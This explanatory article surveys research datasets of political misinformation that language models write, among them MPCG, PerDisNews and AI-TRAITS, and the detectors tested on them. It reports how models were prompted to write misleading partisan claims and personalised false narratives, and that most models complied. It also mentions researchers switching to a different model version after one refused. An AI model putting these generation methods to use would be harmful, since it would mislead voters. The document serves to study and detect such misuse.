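# Political misinformation written by language models for research, and the risk of misuse

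## Fact-checks, language models and synthetic datasets

A synthetic misinformation dataset is a collection of false or misleading texts that researchers have had a language model write. (A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text on request; ChatGPT runs on one.) To generate political claims, researchers can take a statement that professional fact-checkers have already examined, give the model background documents about it, and ask for a new claim in the voice of a partisan. They then rate each new claim for truth and store them all. The datasets serve mainly to train and test software that flags false claims. Because they inevitably contain political falsehoods that others could spread, researchers have to decide how much to publish.

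### Misinformation, disinformation and misleading claims

For example, the public library in the invented town of Tarnwick closed for roof repairs from the start of March to the end of September, then reopened.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. A resident who finds the library locked for repairs and sincerely posts that the council has closed it for good is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A campaign manager who has read the repair contract and knows the closure is temporary, but prints the same claim on a leaflet, is spreading disinformation. *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025), which presents a test set for detecting disinformation in news articles, also includes intent in its definition.

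A misleading claim leads people to a false belief, even if each fact in it is true. The figure in "Library visits in Tarnwick fell by more than half under this mayor" could be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the problem with the library's roof will conclude that the townspeople lost interest in the library or that the mayor underfunded it.

The resident's post and the campaign's leaflet contain the same sentence, so software that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Intent is even harder to use as a test when a researcher had a model write the claim and nobody has spread it. Papers in this field use "misinformation" and "disinformation" for much the same material, but "misinformation" is safer because it doesn't require a guess about motive.

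### What a fact-check contains

Many datasets of political claims come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. It began in 2007 at the Tampa Bay Times, a Florida newspaper, and now belongs to the Poynter Institute. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, PolitiFact's online archive contains more than 25,000 fact-checks.

The articles list the speaker, the date and setting, the claim, a picture of a dial with the rating, and some topic tags at the top, followed by a short summary, the full text and a list of sources. Jacobson and Min (2026) use this layout in *Do the housing bill's benefits go to people in US illegally?*, which checks a senator's remark from a television interview. In *MPCG*, a project that rewrites political claims in partisan voices, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) found that the body of most articles opens with the claim and its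 background, turns to the debunking with a transition sentence, goes through the evidence and ends with the rating.

In a Tarnwick version, the speaker might be a council candidate at a debate in May of the following year, and the claim would be the one about library visits. The background is that the candidate cited the town's annual report, which contains the figure. The evidence is the repair contract and monthly counts that show visits back to normal in October. The sources are those documents and an interview with the librarian. A dataset builder who can separate the background that made the claim believable from the evidence that rebuts it can use the background to write new claims and the evidence to judge them.

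The rating comes from a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. According to Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013), a writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides. The table gives shortened versions of Adair's definitions and the number of articles with each rating, out of the 22,408 that Chong and colleagues collected up to March 2025.

| Rating | Meaning | Articles |
|---|---|---|
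| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 2,263 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | 3,187 |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 3,431 |
| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression | 3,407 |
| False | Not accurate | 7,010 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 3,110 |

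Reasonable editors could rate the candidate's claim about the library either Half True or Mostly False. Misleading claims tend to fall in the middle of the scale.

Such an archive appeals to dataset builders because journalists have already done the hard part, deciding how true each claim is, and have written down their reasons. The fixed layout also lets a program extract the same fields every time. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, downloaded the archive from 2007 to October 2024 and took seven fields for each claim, including the statement, its source, the dates, the topic tags and the verdict. After cleaning, they had 24,611 claims from 4,759 sources, which included politicians and generic labels such as "Facebook post".

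The archive is a poor sample of political speech. PolitiFact's staff do not check opinions, and Adair says they choose among other statements partly by asking whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder if it is true. They are therefore picking claims that already look doubtful. False outnumbers True by three to one in the table, but that ratio does not measure how often politicians get things wrong.

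### Detectors and their scores

A detector is a model that predicts a claim's veracity label, which is a rating of how true the claim is. Researchers usually train a detector on claims with known labels and test it on others they held back. Some detectors get only the claim's text, while others also get evidence.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims for which the predicted label is correct. It can flatter a useless detector. Suppose Tarnwick's newspaper has rated 100 claims, of which 10 are True, 30 Half True and 60 False. A program that stamps False on everything is right 60 times out of 100. Now compare a detector with this record:

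| Correct label | Predicted True | Predicted Half True | Predicted False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (10 claims) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Half True (30 claims) | 4 | 18 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| False (60 claims) | 5 | 19 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Its accuracy is also 60 percent (6 + 18 + 36), but it identifies some claims in every class, which precision and recall show. Recall is the share of the claims in a class that the detector finds. It found 6 of the 10 True claims, so its recall for that class is 0.60. Precision is the share of its predictions for a class that are right. The detector predicted True 15 times and was right 6 times, so its precision is 0.40. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the classes, so the 10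 True claims count as much as the 60 False ones.

This detector's macro-F1 is 0.56. The program that always predicts False has an F1 of 0.75 on the False claims (precision 0.60, recall 1) and zero on the other two classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.25.

The Tarnwick proportions are close to the real ones. Chong and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six ratings into three, because their detectors could not distinguish neighbouring ratings, and got almost exactly 10 percent True, 30 percent Half True and 60 percent False. They then discarded claims until the classes were equal in size. Accuracy and macro-F1 are usually close on a balanced set, which makes results easier to read, but only 6,789 of the 22,408 claims remained.

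DeVerna and colleagues gave standard language models, mostly from 2024, only a claim and its source and asked them to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings. The models scored low, with macro-F1 between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

### From hand-written claims to generated ones

Detectors need labelled examples, and for years there were hardly any. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, called this shortage a bottleneck and noted that the first public dataset for the task, from 2014, held 221 statements. Wang's own dataset, LIAR, contains 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, each with its speaker, party, setting and label. (The "barely-true" label is an old name for Mostly False.) The best detector Wang trained on LIAR reached 27 percent accuracy over the six ratings, compared with 21 percent for always choosing the most common rating.

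The wording of a short political statement reveals little about whether it is true, so a detector needs evidence to check it against. PolitiFact's articles contain that evidence, but Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *FEVER* that journalists' justifications were not in a form a machine could use, so they had people make up claims for which the evidence was known in advance.

Annotators first wrote simple claims from a random sentence in the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping in a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more general or more specific. An annotator might change "Tarnwick library opened in 1911" to "Tarnwick swimming pool opened in 1911", for example. In the second stage, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough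 information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. A team of 50 people produced 185,445 claims. The guidelines advised spending no more than two to three minutes labelling each claim; at three minutes each, labelling alone would take more than 9,000 hours. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim in a more interesting way than adding "not".

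Wikipedia claims do not cover medicine or election law, and few groups could afford to repeat the exercise for each new subject. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, gave this cost as their reason for automating the writing. Their system used two small text-generating models. The first took a passage and a name or number in it and wrote a question with that answer, such as "When did Tarnwick library open?" The second turned the question and answer back into a statement. The statement is a supported claim if the answer is right, and a refuted one if the answer has been replaced with a similar but wrong one, such as 1924. A question about something elsewhere in the same Wikipedia article produces a claim that the passage neither supports nor refutes. Each claim's label follows from how the claim was made, so nobody has to add it by hand. The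 system generated nearly 800,000 claims.

On supported and refuted claims from FEVER, a detector trained only on generated claims reached a macro-F1 of 78 out of 100, compared with 95 for the same kind of detector trained on the full set of human-written claims. The generated claims helped more when there was very little human data. On a harder version of the test, a detector trained on just 50 human-labelled claims per class scored 53, but it scored 79 when it was trained on the generated claims first. The generated claims cost almost nothing to produce, and this improvement was about as strong an argument for synthetic data as any result from that period.

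The system's claims were shallow. Pan and colleagues found that, in a sample of FEVER's human-written claims, 38 percent of the supported ones and 16 percent of the refuted ones required common sense or outside knowledge to check. Their system mostly could not produce claims like these. The gap is wider for political claims. Swapping 1911 for 1924 makes a claim false, but the candidate's claim about library visits contains no wrong name or number. Writing that kind of claim requires choosing which facts to mention and which to leave out.

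### Language models as writers and judges

Large language models can do this without a special system of question-writers. They need only a prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, including instructions and any accompanying documents. Most models in this research are instruction-tuned. After the first stage of training, a model only continues the text it receives, so developers train it further on requests and suitable replies until it follows instructions.

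Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but this training has been inconsistent for political falsehoods. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports that only three of the models tested, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any category. Refusals still hinder researchers. Chong and colleagues first tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta, but it refused their prompts so often that they switched to another version of it.

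Llama is an open-weight model, which means that Meta publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main models private and sell access over the internet. Because users of an open-weight model have their own copies, another group can rerun an experiment on the identical model years later, which makes such models well suited to research. It also means that the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy or see what people do with it.

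The first datasets of this kind reworked existing falsehoods. For *Disinformation Detection* (2023), researchers used ChatGPT to make three datasets for testing detectors. One contains 23,278 light rewrites of human-written disinformation. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues had ten models write English news articles based on 20 disinformation narratives and judged the articles convincing.

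Later projects added a persona, which can be of two kinds. A speaker persona is a political identity in whose voice the model writes, and an audience persona is a description of the reader for whom it tailors the text. Four projects matter most here:

- MPCG, from Chong and colleagues, has a model restate PolitiFact claims over three rounds as a Democrat, a Republican and a Moderate.
- PerDisNews, the dataset behind *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), consists of English news articles for seven audiences that differ in politics, age or area of residence.
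- AI-TRAITS (2025) does something similar in several languages for 150 audience personas, according to *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026).
- VEX-Bench, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, built from 5,880 articles by seven recent models, measures how much checking work machine-written misinformation would make for fact-checkers.

Labelling is again a problem with collections of this size, because a freely written claim does not come with a label, as a claim with a swapped date does. Each claim has to be read and labelled, increasingly by an LLM judge, a language model that rates or labels text in place of a person. Chong and colleagues generated 10,170 claims and had a model label all of them in about two days. At FEVER's rate of three minutes per claim, the same work would have taken a person about 500 hours.

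Huang and colleagues cite studies in which an LLM judge's verdict changed with the order of the texts, and others in which LLM judges favoured text they had generated themselves. As a precaution, Huang's team had two people score 100 of the articles independently and settle their disagreements, then compared the judge's scores with the agreed ones.

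## How source documents become a misleading claim

Chong and colleagues built MPCG so that one model writes new claims from the background half of a fact-check and another judges them against the evidence half.

### Splitting the article

The method starts with all 22,408 PolitiFact articles. They vary too much in length and style for simple rules to divide them reliably, so the team used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, to find each article's transition sentence. This sentence often begins with "But" or is a question such as "Is the candidate right?"

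The model copied the sentences that came from the article's listed sources. Those before the transition sentence became the source documents, which give background on the seed claim (the existing claim from which a model writes new ones). Those after it became the evidence. The model had to leave out the rating and the transition sentence.

Chong and colleagues call the source documents "Misinformation Sources", even for claims that PolitiFact rated True. For a True claim, these documents are ordinary background, and the evidence on the other side of the split confirms the claim.

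The team read 50 of the results and found no problem in 36 (72 percent). In 9 (18 percent), debunking text was mixed into the source documents, and in the remaining 5 the model had done both halves poorly. The extracted text also often covered only some of the article's sources. With a sample of 50, the real share of results with contaminated source documents could plausibly be between 10 and 31 percent.

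A single stray sentence is enough to cause this. Suppose the Tarnwick article reports that the candidate took the figure for library visits from the town's annual report, adds that a footnote there mentions building work, and only then begins the checking with "But". The footnote ends up in the source documents, so a model that was supposed to write from the candidate's side of the story is also given the information about the building work.

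People can do the splitting instead. For *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), which also uses PolitiFact articles, annotators deleted the ruling section by hand, along with any conclusion that repeated earlier text or followed from it, to keep explicit verdicts from biasing an automated fact-checker. Chong and colleagues considered their own error rate acceptable, which is reasonable for a stress test of detectors. The errors are more of a problem for anyone who wants to know why the model generated the claims it did.

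### From seed to claim

Only 678 of the articles served as seeds for generation. They were the test portion of the balanced dataset, with 226 articles for each of the merged labels True, Half True and False. Some of the False seeds probably contain a little truth, because a quarter of the False articles in the full archive (3,407 of 13,527) were originally labelled Mostly False.

Chong and colleagues write the generation step as a function:

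$$C_k = G(C_{<k},\ C_0,\ C_O,\ S,\ R_k,\ D_k)$$

G stands for the whole procedure of prompting the Llama model. The table explains the other symbols using the Tarnwick fact-check and two invented parties. The Harbour Party supports the mayor, and the Orchard Party opposes her.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| $C_k$ | The new claim, at position k in the sequence of personas | A claim in the voice of a Harbour supporter |
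| $C_{<k}$ | Claims from earlier rounds, if there are any | An Orchard version from the round before |
| $C_0$ | The seed claim | "Library visits in Tarnwick fell by more than half under this mayor" |
| $C_O$ | The author of the seed claim | The council candidate |
| $S$ | The source documents | The annual report, with its totals for visits and spending |
| $R_k$ | The name of the persona | Harbour Party supporter |
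| $D_k$ | A description of the persona | Backs the mayor and wants more spending on public services |

The evidence, consisting of the repair contract and the monthly visitor counts, is introduced only when another model labels the finished claim. It does not appear in the function.

G has five steps within one conversation, so the model's earlier answers remain in its context. The model first reasons about the seed and the source documents from the persona's standpoint, including what to stress and what to play down. It then writes a claim of at most 20 words, adds a sentence on the claim's purpose and another on how and why it changed the seed, and puts everything into a fixed format. In the second and third rounds, the prompt also contains claims generated earlier.

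The first round produced 2,034 of the 10,170 claims, and each of the next two produced 4,068. With 678 seeds, that is 3, 6 and 6 claims per seed, or 15 in all. Chong and colleagues do not explain the increase from three to six, but the numbers fit a design in which the three personas take turns in every possible order. Any of the three can go first, which gives three claims. Each of those claims can go to either of the other two personas, which gives six, and each of the six then goes to the remaining persona, which gives six more.

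Other figures in the paper fit this reading. Each persona wrote 678 claims in the first round and 1,356 in each later round, as it would if all six orders were used equally. The team also compared 4,068 pairs of claims from the second and third rounds, so each third-round claim seems to have come from a single second-round claim. But the counts alone do not establish the order, because chains that returned to their first persona (Democrat, Republican, Democrat) would produce the same totals.

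Each seed produced 15 claims, so the dataset is much narrower than its size suggests, and any mistake in splitting an article affects all 15. If 18 percent of the 678 seeds had debunking text in their source documents, the problem affected about 1,800 claims.

### One budget figure, two claims

Suppose one of the source documents is Tarnwick's annual report, which correctly shows that spending on the library rose 60 percent, from £400,000 to £640,000, in the same year that visits fell by more than half.

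The repair contract, in the evidence half of the fact-check, shows that £290,000 of the library's spending went on the roof. The rest came to £350,000, which was less than the year before.

From the annual report alone, a model writing as a Harbour supporter might produce this:

> This mayor raised library spending by 60 percent in a single year.

As an Orchard supporter, it might produce this:

> Tarnwick spent 60 percent more on its library last year, and visits fell by more than half.

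Readers of the Harbour claim will probably picture new books and longer opening hours, although spending on everything except the roof went down. Readers of the Orchard claim will probably decide that the mayor spent heavily on a library that people were abandoning. The parties use the same true figure to support opposite conclusions, and both conclusions depend on the reader not knowing about the roof.

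The model never received the contract either, so unlike the campaign manager, who has read it, the model could not have hidden it. The crucial omission in this example happened when the researchers divided the article, before the model wrote anything. An honest Harbour supporter who had only the annual report could easily have written the same sentence.

### Why a request for a coherent claim can mislead

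Chong and colleagues asked the model for a claim that was persuasive, factually coherent, and consistent with the seed and the source documents. They did not ask it to lie, but several features of the design could still produce misleading claims.

The seeds are an obvious source of error. A third of them are False and another third Half True, so a model that agrees with its seed will often repeat an error. But the persona is free to disagree, and an Orchard persona that rejects a false Harbour claim may well end up telling the truth. Human raters labelled only 48 of 363 sampled generated claims False, about 13 percent, which suggests that a false seed does not necessarily lead to a false claim.

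When a seed did need correcting, the source documents are also supposed to lack the correction. This makes the coherence test easy to pass, because a claim can agree with every sentence in the prompt and still be wrong. The persona adds a reason to pick some facts over others, and the 20-word limit leaves little room for a qualification such as "mostly because of the roof".

This account is an inference from how MPCG works. Chong and colleagues tested only a small part of it, in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. They had GPT-4o-mini score 270 generated claims on five-point scales.

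| What the team removed | What GPT-4o-mini scored | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Relevance to the sources and earlier claims | 3.54 | 3.40 |
| Role descriptions | Consistency with the persona | 4.63 | 4.56 |

Chong and colleagues call the differences modest and conclude that the extra context improves the claims. Even that may overstate the effect, because the drops are 0.14 and 0.07 points, reported without a margin of error, and come from one LLM judge. Claims written without the source documents were almost as relevant to those documents as claims written with them, so the seed alone seems to supply most of the topic. Removing a role description presumably left the word "Democrat" or "Republican" in the prompt, and language models are trained on plenty of text about both parties.

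More importantly, neither score measures whether a claim misleads anyone. The ablation does not show what happens when the model receives the evidence, has no persona, or is allowed 60 words. Chong and colleagues also do not compare claims from True seeds with claims from False ones. That comparison would be informative because a misleading claim written from a True seed could not have inherited its fault from the seed.

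Researchers could fairly easily test whether leaving the evidence out of the prompt makes claims mislead more often. They could generate each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and have fact-checkers rate both versions without knowing which was which. Repeating the test with a politically neutral speaker would show how much the persona adds.

Some of the output makes no factual claim. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be closer to opinion, as "Tarnwick deserves a better library" would be. They also ran 300 claims from 20 articles through a tool that estimates whether a claim can be checked. It rated 231 (77 percent) as checkable, but 203 of those needed a web search first. Only 28 contained enough information to check as they stood, perhaps because the sentences were only 20 words long.

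### Inventing, rewriting and selecting

A model can mislead by making up a story, altering a true one, or choosing which true facts to include. *MegaFake* (2024), a dataset of machine-written fake news, distinguishes prompting a model to fabricate news from having it rewrite existing articles. It notes that rewriting mostly changes how a story is presented and does not create new false facts.

An invented story about Tarnwick might claim that the mayor had secretly sold the library building. A rewrite might change a notice that the library is closed until the end of September to say it is "closed until further notice". A fact-checker could disprove the sale by looking up who owns the building, and correct the date by reading the original notice.

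The Harbour and Orchard claims are examples of selecting. The town hall's records support every word of them, so to see what is wrong, a fact-checker has to work out what a reader would conclude and then look for a missing fact that would change that conclusion.

*AVCORP* (2026) catalogues forms of deceptive communication, including several ways of doing this. Cherry-picking means presenting only the favourable evidence, as the Harbour claim does. Misframing means putting accurate information in a skewed context. The Orchard claim comes close by setting the spending beside the visits, as if the money had been meant to attract visitors that year. Strategic omission means arranging a true account so that its omissions lead to a false conclusion. The term fits the campaign manager better than the model, because "strategic" implies that someone knew what they were leaving out.

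Professional campaigns seem to rely heavily on selection. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) reported that Half True accounted for 32 percent of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements and 22 percent of its national ratings overall. False and Pants on Fire together accounted for 18 percent of the advertisement ratings and 29 percent overall. These figures are old, and PolitiFact does not choose advertisements at random. Still, a dataset of only outright falsehoods would probably miss much of what campaigns do.

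Existing detectors handle selection badly because they mostly compare what a claim says with the evidence. To address this, *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits critical hidden evidence, meaning information that would make the claim's implied message much less plausible if the reader had it.

The paper's system, TRACER, applies this definition in stages. For the Harbour claim, it would first sort the evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out. The claim presents the 60 percent rise but leaves out the repair contract and a note that the library has appointed a new librarian.

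Next, the system would infer the claim's message, perhaps that the mayor is investing in better library services. It would then list what has to be true for that message to hold, such as that the extra money paid for services, and consider what follows if that were false. The message would no longer hold, so any hidden evidence about where the money went is critical. The system would therefore treat the contract as critical, but not the new librarian, and change its verdict from True to Half True.

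Tang and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 14,994 PolitiFact claims, with 2,000 from 2020 to 2025 set aside for testing. Adding TRACER to existing fact-checking methods raised F1 on Half True claims by up to 16 points. With one method, which breaks a claim into smaller claims and checks them in turn, macro-F1 over all three classes rose from 59.4 to 65.7. These substantial gains support the view that omission needs separate treatment. However, the system had an advantage because PolitiFact's journalists had already found the hidden evidence. TRACER can identify a repair contract as relevant, but someone still has to obtain it.

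Leaving things out is also normal. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news stories into eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. One type, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in false news. A 20-word claim has to omit almost everything about its subject, so counting omissions would be a poor way to find misleading claims. The definition in *The Missing Parts* is more useful because it depends on whether the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion.

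A misleading story can do harm even when its numbers are correct. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained language models on posts making a misleading claim about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, varying the number separately from the wording. The misleading wording led the models to repeat the story even when the number was not inflated. People may react differently from language models, but a fact-checker who confirms only the figure in the Harbour claim would not address the misleading part.

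### How far the claims drift

MPCG's three rounds are meant to imitate how a claim changes as people with different politics pass it on. Chong and colleagues measured the change with cosine similarity. For this, a small language model converts each claim into a list of numbers, and claims with related meanings get similar lists. Identical claims score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

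| Claims compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Seed and first round | 0.644 |
| Seed and second round | 0.625 |
| Seed and third round | 0.618 |
| First and second round | 0.699 |
| Second and third round | 0.698 |

Almost all of the drop in average similarity to the seed happens in the first rewrite, although Chong and colleagues describe a steady decline. A seed compared with itself would score 1, so the first rewrite lowers the average by 0.356, the second by another 0.019 and the third by 0.007. Detectors' scores also fell mostly in the first rewrite.

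A likely reason is that the prompt contains the seed and its source documents in every round, which keeps the model's output close to the starting point. A Tarnwick resident who hears about the library from a neighbour's cousin has only the latest version, and a simulation of that situation might drift much further.

Cosine similarity also shows little about truth. "The library reopened in October" and "The library did not reopen in October" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they would probably score as very similar. The drift results show that the generated claims stay roughly on topic while changing in wording and emphasis, but not that they become more false from round to round.

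In *The Stepwise Deception*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how a true news story gradually becomes distorted. They placed 40 GPT-4o-mini agents in a simulated social network. Each agent had a personality, a memory and one of four roles. Spreaders passed the news on, commentators interpreted it, verifiers checked it and bystanders mostly watched. Every simulated day, the agents exchanged versions of the story with their neighbours and rewrote their own.

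GPT-4o-mini then scored each version from 1 to 10 on how far it had moved from the original in six features, such as emotional tone, certainty and added information. Political news ended at an average of 6.59 and science news at 3.47. Liu and colleagues report consistent results from 120 true stories on five topics, all published after the model's training data ended.

In another experiment, on a terrorism story, removing the commentators reduced the drift more than removing any other role, while removing the spreaders made little difference. Repeating a story seems to change it less than interpreting it does, which is consistent with the idea that a persona's choice of emphasis matters in MPCG.

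The simulation also comes closer than MPCG's ablation to testing what happens when corrective evidence is missing. Drift increased when Liu and colleagues removed the verifiers. When they added an official agent that issued verified information once a story had strayed too far, the final score was 4.56, compared with 6.38 without it. The first correction's effect faded over several days, and a second correction lowered the scores again.

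The six features measure how far a story departs from the original text, and none measures falsehood. An accurate version with a chattier style, a more emotional tone and some correct background added would score high. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the stories it scored, so the same blind spots could affect both steps.

Common flaws in the design of social simulations that use language models are a broader reason for caution about treating such drift as human behaviour. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 of these simulations and found that 91.1 percent broke at least one of six principles for a valid experiment. One principle is that researchers should not instruct the agents to behave in the way they hope to observe.

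The review's team re-ran five experiments, including a game of telephone in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original researchers had told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message degraded faster. The team found no statistically significant difference between this chain and one whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. In a fake news simulation, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Deleting that line cut the share of agents who believed the news from 56 to 33 percent.

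The commentators in *The Stepwise Deception* interpret the news because that is their assigned role, and MPCG's personas reframe claims because the prompt instructs them to. The amount of drift in either project therefore depends partly on the researchers' instructions, and it is weak evidence of how quickly a rumour would change among real people. MPCG's rounds are easier to defend as a way to generate many different claims from one seed.

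## What a political persona changes in the text

MPCG gives the model a persona to write as, while PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS give it a persona to write for. Suppose Tarnwick council correctly announces that the library has reopened after seven months of roof repairs.

| Persona | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Party supporter | Speaker | The mayor has given the library a sound roof, and it is open again. |
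| Orchard Party supporter | Speaker | It took this mayor seven months to reopen the town's library. |
| Pensioners | Audience | Remember quiet mornings in the reading room? Your library is open again. |
| Students | Audience | Exams coming up? The library's open again, and the desks are free. |

The mayor gets credit or blame depending on the speaker's party. The two versions written for specific audiences don't mention the mayor, and they give different reasons to care about the same news.

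The two kinds of persona would also suit different kinds of misuse. Someone running fake accounts could use speaker personas to make a few people look like a crowd of ordinary voters. Someone spreading one false story to many groups could use audience personas to adapt it for each group, but these personas are of little use without a way to get each version to the right readers. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, which introduced PerDisNews, acknowledges this objection and examines only whether models can write such texts.

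In practice, writing for a political group overlaps with writing as a member of it. An easy way to address Orchard supporters is to write as one of them, and when models wrote for a specified audience, their use of the word category that includes "we" and "our" increased most.

### AI-TRAITS: one story for 150 audiences

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, built AI-TRAITS from 324 false narratives taken from earlier studies and collections of fact-checked stories. Each of the 150 audience personas combines one of six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Russia, Ukraine and India), one of five generations and one of five political orientations from far left to far right. The country determines the language, which is English, Portuguese, Russian or Hindi.

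Eight models available at the end of 2024 wrote the texts: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and small open-weight versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna. Each model answered every prompt three times, with and without an audience persona, for a total of 1,596,672 texts. An audience persona raised overall compliance from 78.2 to 82.2 percent.

The 150 personas cover every combination of attributes, and some describe odd readers. Thirty are children, because Generation Alpha here means people aged 12 or under, and these include far-right children in India and far-left children in Ukraine.

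Leite and colleagues used a classifier to check the texts for 11 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, slogans and appeals to fear. Personalised texts contained 4.28 different techniques on average, 42 percent more than the 3.01 in texts for no particular audience. Texts for far-right readers (4.51) and far-left readers (4.44) contained more than those for centrists (3.93), and the reader's generation made little difference.

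Texts for Brazil and India averaged more than five techniques, while those for the other four countries averaged fewer than four. However, Leite and colleagues compared every country with a single baseline that mixes all four languages, so the gap could come partly from how the classifier handles Portuguese and Hindi.

The 42 percent increase may also overstate the effect of the persona itself. The 4.28 average covers only texts that an LLM judge rated as personalised, while the 3.01 average covers all usable texts without a persona. The judge accepted far more of Grok's texts than of Vicuna's, so the two averages come from different mixtures of models. If Grok uses more rhetoric than Vicuna with or without a persona, that alone would widen the gap. Text length could also contribute, because longer texts have room for more techniques, but Leite and colleagues do not give separate lengths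 for the two groups.

For the English texts, the team also counted words in categories from a standard psychological dictionary. The next table gives the two categories that increased most for each audience. The figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Audience | Largest increase | Second largest |
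|---|---|---|
| United States | Belonging ("we", "community"), 0.71 | Appeal ("best", "beautiful"), 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | Ethnic and national labels, 0.73 | Belonging, 0.65 |
| Baby Boomers | Memory ("remember", "nostalgia"), 1.02 | Belonging, 0.72 |
| Generation X | Memory, 0.87 | Ethnic and national labels, 0.64 |
| Millennials | Ethnic and national labels, 0.56 | Belonging, 0.45 |
| Generation Z | Internet slang, 0.73 | Present time ("now", "today"), 0.56 |
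| Generation Alpha | Belonging, 0.69 | Internet slang, 0.63 |
| Far left | Belonging, 0.63 | Memory, 0.51 |
| Left | Memory, 0.55 | Belonging, 0.55 |
| Centrist | Memory, 0.61 | Ethnic and national labels, 0.52 |
| Right | Ethnic and national labels, 0.64 | Belonging, 0.59 |
| Far right | Belonging, 0.77 | Ethnic and national labels, 0.70 |

Age changed the vocabulary more distinctively than politics did, adding nostalgia to texts for the old and slang to texts for the young. Texts for the far left and the far right both gained "we" words most of all. The other political differences were modest, with more moral vocabulary for the far left (0.46) and more social-group labels for the right and far right. Word counts don't measure what a text argues, so two texts with similar vocabularies may still argue for opposing views. The researchers had also asked the models to mention nationalities,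 which accounts for some of the increase in ethnic and national labels.

The LLM judge, Qwen 2.5, decided whether each text reflected each attribute of its intended reader. Qwen was also one of the eight writers.

| Model | Country | Generation | Political orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 99.4% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 51.9% | 75.6% |
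| Qwen 2.5 | 88.7% | 29.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 93.1% | 30.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.6% | 15.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 | 78.1% | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 63.8% | 22.7% | 36.5% |

Annotators did not reliably agree on whether a text reflected its reader's political orientation. This is harder to show than the reader's country, which a text can reflect by naming a city. Two annotators fluent in the language read each of 424 sample texts, and a third settled their disagreements. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For political orientation, kappa was 0.55 in Portuguese, 0.26 in English, 0.13 in Hindi and 0.07 in Russian. These figures come from a choice between personalised and not personalised, which the team adopted after annotators struggled to tell moderate from high personalisation.

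Qwen's verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 against the settled human labels, which Leite and colleagues fairly describe as near-human reliability. Matching human readers is not much of an achievement here, though, because two fluent readers of Russian can barely agree on whether a text is aimed at the right or the left. The ranking of models in the table is probably sound, since the gaps are so wide, but the exact percentages for political orientation deserve little trust.

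The annotators rated 27 percent of the texts for centrists as personalised, compared with 46 to 55 percent for the other four orientations. Only 55 texts were for centrists, but a plausible explanation for the gap is that centrists have no well-known set of slogans to borrow.

### PerDisNews: what a description of the reader adds

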